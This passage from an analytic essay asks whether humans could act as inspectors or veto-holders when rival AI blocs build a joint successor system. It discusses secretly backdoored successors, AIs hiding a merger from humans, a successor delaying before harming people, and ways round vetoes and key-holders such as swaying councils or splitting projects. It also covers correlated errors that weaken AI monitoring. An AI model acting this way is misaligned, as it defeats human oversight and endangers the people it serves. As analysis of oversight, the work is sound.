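An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how the replacement could work without trust. If one side breaks the agreement when it has replaced 30% of its infrastructure, it has to fight that 30% as well as its adversary. If each side starts with a strength of 100, and strength depends only on infrastructure, the side that breaks the agreement has 70 left against a combined 130. Its chances get worse as the replacement continues. Either side could still hide a data centre, but the successor would control most of the infrastructure on both sides and would search for hidden sites itself, taking over the job that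 humans might otherwise have kept longest.

The early stages are more dangerous if one side is stronger. If A has a strength of 150 and B has 100, A can still win by breaking the agreement at the start. Once A has replaced a sixth of its machines, its strength falls to 125, and the replaced machines raise the opposing side's strength to 125. Accurate reports on A's progress would therefore matter most at the beginning.

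This assumes that the new machines will enforce the agreement. If one side had secretly arranged to control them, the first example would be reversed. With 30% of the machines replaced on both sides, that side would control all 100 of its own machines and 30 of its rival's, leaving the rival with 70. An inspector's correct count of the new chips would then show only how far the takeover had gone.

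The 2026 scenario, in which Agent-4 and Elara-3 examined each other, also ends with a Consensus-1. Agent-4's Chinese ally receives half of outer space, Agent-4 receives a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Making enough of the new chips takes most of a year. In the meantime, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and human inspectors enforce the limits on the rest. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and it later replaces the human inspectors as a permanent, impartial arbiter while the AI systems pursue their aims in space.

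Even the AI systems that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that it will keep their bargain. Earlier in the story, Agent-4 and the Chinese system Deep-1 merge without any inspectors. They spread hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout a Chinese company, so that each system depends on the other, and hide the arrangement from the humans there.

The two scenarios don't independently support the idea of a joint successor, because the later one takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its writer first tried other endings, but they ran into problems. He was surprised to end up so close to the original and wondered whether this reflected something about the world or only his own lack of imagination.

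### A temporary job for humans

Two blocs that built a successor together might hire humans to watch its construction in person. Guards could keep each bloc's machines off the site unless the other's were present. They could also check that the installed program's fingerprint matched the agreed one, count the new chips and watch the old ones being shredded.

Humans could also supply the random numbers used in training, so that neither bloc could tamper with them to plant a backdoor. A person could roll a die a hundred times in front of both blocs. The rolls would contain enough randomness for an agreed program to generate all the random numbers needed for training.

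Yet none of these checks would reveal the new system's goals to the humans. The parents might know them, since they would design the system and could test it, but they would have no obligation to explain them honestly. Good behaviour afterwards would be weak evidence. In the *AI 2027* ending where humans die, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on them, because its chances improve as it gains power, and people trust it more the longer nothing goes wrong. Human witnesses could therefore do their job perfectly and still help to create a system that would harm them.

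The humans would have the most influence while the work was unfinished. If both blocs needed the humans' reports, either bloc could delay the handover until a disputed count was settled. Once the successor controlled the chips on both sides, no decision would depend on a count any longer.

A known end date would also make bribery harder to prevent, because the monitors would soon have no future pay to lose. The blocs could promise them a large payment after the role ends, but by then the blocs would have shut down and their successor would hold all the money. The blocs could program the successor to pay, but the humans couldn't confirm that it would.

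### Could the blocs build such a system?

Dai's merger works only if someone can separate each parent's aims from the rest of the system. Assadi argues in the AXRP interview that in both AI systems and human brains, values are mixed up with everything else the system has learned rather than stored in a separate file. Present neural networks have no obvious list of aims to extract and average.

Dai thought the parents might not need such a list. They could find the parts of each network that represent its aims and have the successor maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He also argued that if AI systems with separable aims were nearly as capable as others, they would outcompete them because they could merge and coordinate better. But nobody has shown that systems with separable aims would be nearly as capable.

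An average also needs a common scale. If A's network scores outcomes from 0 to 1,000 and B's scores them from 0 to 1, equal weights would make B's wishes almost irrelevant. The blocs would have to negotiate the scale, and Dai accepted that they would probably need to look inside the networks to do it.

The appendix to *AI 2027* avoids averaging by having the successor follow a written treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that anyone who can make a superintelligence obey a developer's written rules can make it obey a treaty instead. They describe this as impossible today. A developer can train an AI system on written rules but can't check whether it has adopted them or has only learned to appear obedient. In their stories the AI systems have solved this problem, and without that assumption Consensus-1 couldn't be dependable.

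A successor's aims may also change after it is built. Assadi expects the values of AI systems to drift as people and companies make new versions and copy the successful ones. If a successor's values drifted in the same way, checking them once during construction would not be enough, and merging would lose the advantage that Dai saw in it. His interviewer, Filan, suggests that designers might make AI systems easier to inspect and upgrade, but observes that the systems have so far tended to become bigger and more confusing.

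The blocs could protect themselves against drift by remaining separate and giving the new system power only to enforce their treaty. Guive Assadi calls such a system a "treaty bot" in *The case for AI property rights*. Each bloc would have a reason to check the bot and the other bloc's hidden sites, so human monitors might still have work.

Assadi doubts that treaty bots would solve every problem of trust. One party might hide a backdoor in the bot during construction, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. This danger is greatest when one bloc is much more capable than the other. The weaker bloc would be entrusting its future to a system that its rival understood better, and human witnesses could not find a flaw that the bloc itself had missed. The weaker bloc might be safer keeping its own machines and accepting a simple cap on chips, which humans can count.

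## Could humans keep the role after rivalry ends?

When only one AI system is left, it has no treaties for humans to monitor. It might still have a use for humans if it faced new rivals, distrusted its own copies or wanted someone to catch its mistakes. Humans might also have bargained for a permanent place while both blocs still needed them. In either case, some people could keep working, though perhaps not as arbiters.

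### New rivals

Rivalry could return after a victory or merger. The winner might overlook a hidden data centre where the losing side's AI systems are still running, or send out copies of itself whose aims slowly change. If either group grew strong enough to bargain with the winner, both sides would again need someone to check their promises, and human inspectors who had kept up their training could start at once.

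The dominant system might therefore pay inspectors to stand by. In the hardware treaty with d at 0.6, losing the monitor lowers each bloc's payoff by 5 in present value. If a similar rival has a 1% chance of appearing in each period, having inspectors ready is worth about 0.05 per period to the dominant system, a sixtieth of what a bloc earned per period under the treaty.

The dominant system might use its resources better by searching for rivals and destroying them while they were weak than by keeping human inspectors in case one appeared. The inspectors would also be less useful than they were during the rivalry, since a newcomer would have little reason to trust people whom its opponent had fed, housed and paid for decades. To keep them credible, the dominant system would have to leave them independent, giving up some control in peacetime to prepare for a rival that might never appear.

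In the AXRP interview, Assadi argues that the prospect of stronger newcomers could protect humans in another way, because AI systems that expect to become obsolete have reason to respect the property of humans, who will already be obsolete. He compares humans to the people of Alaska, who own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next, and people who fear losing what they own stop working and investing. His example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures were not the only cause.

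Suppose humans do no useful work and there are three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. If B and C seize human property because humans are useless, A can expect the same treatment when it becomes useless too. A therefore has a reason to object, and so does B if it expects to fall behind later. Assadi adds, more tentatively, that AI systems might want to retire and live on their savings.

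Filan first suggests that the systems could rob only those who aren't useful, so they would spare A, which works, but not humans, who don't. Assadi replies that A will one day stop being useful but still own things. Filan answers that progress might end, and the best possible AI system would then have no successor to fear. Assadi thinks fashions and ways of organising business would keep changing, so even an excellent system could go out of date. The best system might also depend on weaker ones that would refuse to work for the same wages if they felt threatened.

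Filan then imagines that the best AI systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. The best could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first. Some simple jobs may also suit small, cheap AI models, so the winners might have to rebuild the kind they had destroyed.

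Humans offer a discouraging example. People don't spare pigs in the hope that AI systems will later spare people, and Filan points out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Assadi responds that animals don't spare each other either, and that until recently hardly anyone expected powerful AI. AI systems, by contrast, would know from the start that later ones would follow them.

Filan also worries that one theft could set off more. He imagines 100 independent AI systems, each with a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. The chance that at least one does so is 39%, and after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks the systems might police each other to protect the property they all rely on.

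Near the end of the interview, Assadi concedes that property rights would offer little protection against a single self-sufficient AI system, or a well-coordinated society of AI systems that no longer depended on the rest of the economy. A joint successor that had absorbed every other AI system would be a case of the first kind. His argument assumes many AI systems that rely on each other and expect to be overtaken, so it applies least once consolidation is complete. He guesses that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction is 5–10% if AI systems have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't.

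Even where the argument works, it protects humans' property but not their work. Assadi doesn't assume that AI systems will want to hire anyone, and he says humans could be "pure rentiers", living on income from land and shares. An inspector would keep a house and a pension but lose the job. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, relies more on continued trade. It proposes that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein expect these rights to allow many small deals that benefit both humans and AI systems. Humans would then need something to sell other than treaty monitoring, because a merger would leave no treaty between the blocs to monitor.

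### Distrust inside a merged system

Two copies of an AI system may start out identical and then spend years doing different work, one running power stations and the other designing chips. Each might learn things that changed its aims. A joint successor might also contain groups of copies that favoured one parent over the other. These factions could want an outsider to check on them, but they would have options that take fewer resources than using humans.

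One option is to compare each copy's weights with a fingerprint of the original and restore any copy that has changed. Filan observes that AI systems could have access to records of each other's training, which would make it easier for them to tell whether another system is like them.

Another option is a jury of the AI system's own copies, picked at random. If a disloyal faction controls 20% of the copies, it has about a 3% chance of holding a majority on a jury of seven and about a 0.1% chance on a jury of 21. A large AI system could run 21 extra copies for an hour more easily than it could brief one human.

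Juries would fail if the faction controlled most of the copies, or if every copy had the same flaw. Copies might miss a fault they shared, and there is some evidence that AI models judge similar models too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. These judges overlooked wrong answers rather than disloyalty, but a jury of identical copies would have the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

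The factions would prefer humans only if several other conditions held. The dispute would have to concern something humans can check, such as whether a building contains extra chips. The humans would have to be harder to bribe, threaten or deceive than a jury. The weaker faction would also need enough power to insist on an outside referee, because a faction that already controls most of the system gains nothing from one. But two factions strong enough to make demands of each other are rival blocs again, even if they share a name, so humans would have work because the rivalry had returned.

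If the factions disagreed only about what the original system had been, humans could have the smaller job of keeping a record of it. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters long, so witnesses could write it down during construction and keep the paper in a vault. A faction that altered every digital record would still have to get into the vault to change the paper copy. But other factions could engrave the fingerprint on metal and guard it themselves, and the human copy would then matter only if their copies didn't match.

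### Mistakes that AI systems share

An AI system that trusted all its copies could still be wrong about, say, whether a new machine was safe. Suppose two AI checkers share a flaw that makes both miss the same 0.5% of breaches. A third checker with that flaw would miss them too. A human who misses 20% of breaches is a much worse inspector than either AI checker, but if the human's mistakes are independent of theirs, only 0.5% × 20% = 0.1% of breaches would escape both AI checkers and the human.

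Current AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 349 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

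Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with the mistakes of more capable models overlapping more. They sorted the models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. They warn that people may come to depend on AI checkers just as those checkers' blind spots converge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth about

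n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide how one sentence related to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

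Humans could add something to such a panel, but they aren't fully independent either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of which involved spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. The errors of humans and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The human groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet missed, or 12.7% of all the questions.

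In the earlier example, the human caught 80% of the breaches that the AI checkers missed. If real inspectors did no better than these groups, far more breaches would go undetected. The table also shows the result for people who saw a list of possible answers from Sonnet before choosing.

| Human checker | Share of the AI checkers' misses that the human also misses | Breaches that escape everyone |
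|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50% |
| Independent, as assumed above | 20% | 0.10% |
| As in Shi and colleagues, without AI help | 63% | 0.32% |
| As in Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet's suggestions | 79% | 0.40% |

The figures are only a rough guide, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models found hard, and their raters were paid online workers. A trained inspector who counts chips might do much better. The comparisons also don't prove that Sonnet's suggestions made people worse at correcting it. But they are a good reason for humans overseeing a merged system to record their own judgement before they see its answer. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that humans and language models tend to err in the same direction when forecasting real events, and that asking the models to think differently from people did not reliably change this.

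False alarms could cancel out much of the benefit. Imagine a million inspections, with breaches in 1,000 of them. The AI checkers miss five breaches, and an independent human catches four of those but also raises false alarms in 5% of honest inspections, or about 50,000 times. The AI checkers can't safely sort the real alarms from the false ones, because they already missed those four breaches. A second independent human who rechecked every alarm would reduce the false ones to about 2,500 but would confirm only about three of the four breaches. These human checks might be worthwhile if a single missed breach could destroy the system, but not if it would only waste some electricity.

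Shi and colleagues had similar trouble deciding when to believe the humans. Someone who always knew which source to trust could have reached 78% accuracy by choosing between the human groups and Sonnet. But the researchers had to rely on signals such as how confident each source was. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, signals and forms of help. Even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than relying only on the more accurate source.

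A merged system might also get independent checks from another machine, either by training an AI system in an unusual way or by keeping an old model that nobody had altered for years. In the example, an old model that independently missed 20% of breaches would do what the human does, but faster and at lower cost. It would need to catch only 37% of the breaches that the newer checkers missed to match Shi's human groups.

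The evidence on whether different designs reduce shared errors is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even a different internal architecture may not be enough. Older models look more promising because, in Kim and colleagues' data, less accurate models had fewer errors in common with others. But Kim and colleagues didn't test old models as checkers of new ones, and an old model might be too weak to understand what it was checking.

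Old models also have a weakness that humans don't yet share. A disloyal faction that got hold of a copy could try a million ways of hiding a breach until it found one that the model missed. It couldn't practice like this on a particular human inspector. Humans may lose this advantage, since Assadi thinks a system could simulate people, perhaps by training on human data.

### Terms that humans secure in advance

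While the blocs still needed witnesses for a joint successor, humans could refuse to certify the handover unless the successor's program gave them a permanent veto over certain actions, or unless they kept physical keys to its machines. Both blocs might agree, since a delay would hurt them both. But the successor would have to honour these terms even after it no longer needed anyone's signature.

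Let g be what the successor would gain by ignoring the veto, F the harm that humans could do to it in return, and w the value it places on keeping the agreement for its own sake. It respects the veto as long as

F + w ≥ g.

Suppose that g is 10 and that humans can do damage worth 12 during the handover. A successor with a w of 0 and one with a w of 15 would then both respect the veto, and humans watching the handover would see no difference between them. Once the successor controls all the chips and F falls to zero, only the one with a w of 15 would still respect the veto. A veto therefore binds a powerful successor only if the successor wants to respect it, or if something other than humans can still punish a breach.

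Other parties have sometimes made a treaty-breaker worse off even when the victim could not. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi describes how the US government made treaties with the Cherokees and encouraged them to adopt modern farming. President Andrew Jackson's government then broke the agreements and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars that followed were expensive. The risk of those consequences did not save the Cherokees, and a successor that had absorbed every rival wouldn't face that risk, since there would be no other parties whose trust it needed.

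Some weaker parties have done better in other cases. In the AXRP interview, Assadi mentions that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala, which had fought alongside the Spanish, kept some of its land after the conquest. The rulers of Hyderabad kept lands and titles throughout British rule in India and lost them in 1948, after the British had left. Conquerors often left local rulers in place because this made a country easier to govern. An AI successor would have that reason only if it wanted to govern humans and found that hard without help.

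Physical keys seem stronger than a written veto because they don't depend on the successor's goodwill. If every chip shut down unless human keyholders approved it each month, the successor would have to obey at first, but it could start designing chips without the lock. If it needed two years to build enough of them, the keys would protect humans for about two years, unless humans also controlled the chip factories. And if hospitals and water supplies ran on the locked chips, the successor might doubt that humans would ever shut the chips down.

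The successor could also try to persuade or frighten the keyholders. Suppose nine people hold parts of the key and any five can approve an action. If the successor has a 10% chance of swaying each one, it has a 0.1% chance of getting five. If the chance for each is 30%, it succeeds 10% of the time. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, but an argument that convinced one of them might convince the rest, and current AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans.

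A successor that was merely constrained by the rule would keep looking for ways round it. If an elected council held the veto, the successor could help friendly candidates win, describe its plans in terms that the council misunderstood, or divide a forbidden project into steps too small to need approval. Under the same rule, a successor that wanted to respect the veto would explain its plans clearly and point out gaps that the drafters had missed. A constraint is also more likely to fail the longer it has to hold. One with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

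Only the parent systems could make the successor actually want to honour the terms, and humans couldn't confirm that they had. Each parent would check that the program protected its own share of the future. Neither would have a reason to check the humans' clause, and both might gain if it failed. The clause would be safer if one parent wanted it too. For example, a weaker bloc might want outsiders to keep a key because it worried that the successor would favour its rival's aims after both parents had shut down. It would then inspect the clause on its own behalf, with far more skill than the humans could.

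Humans could also demand that some AI systems stay outside the merger, so that humans would not be the only ones able to punish a breach. Assadi's argument would then apply again, but the blocs would lose much of what they hoped to gain by merging. It would be simpler for the blocs to compensate humans before the handover. If the blocs used the last months of their rivalry to teach human doctors how to cure a disease, the doctors would still know how afterwards, whereas a promise of future treatment would depend on the successor's aims.
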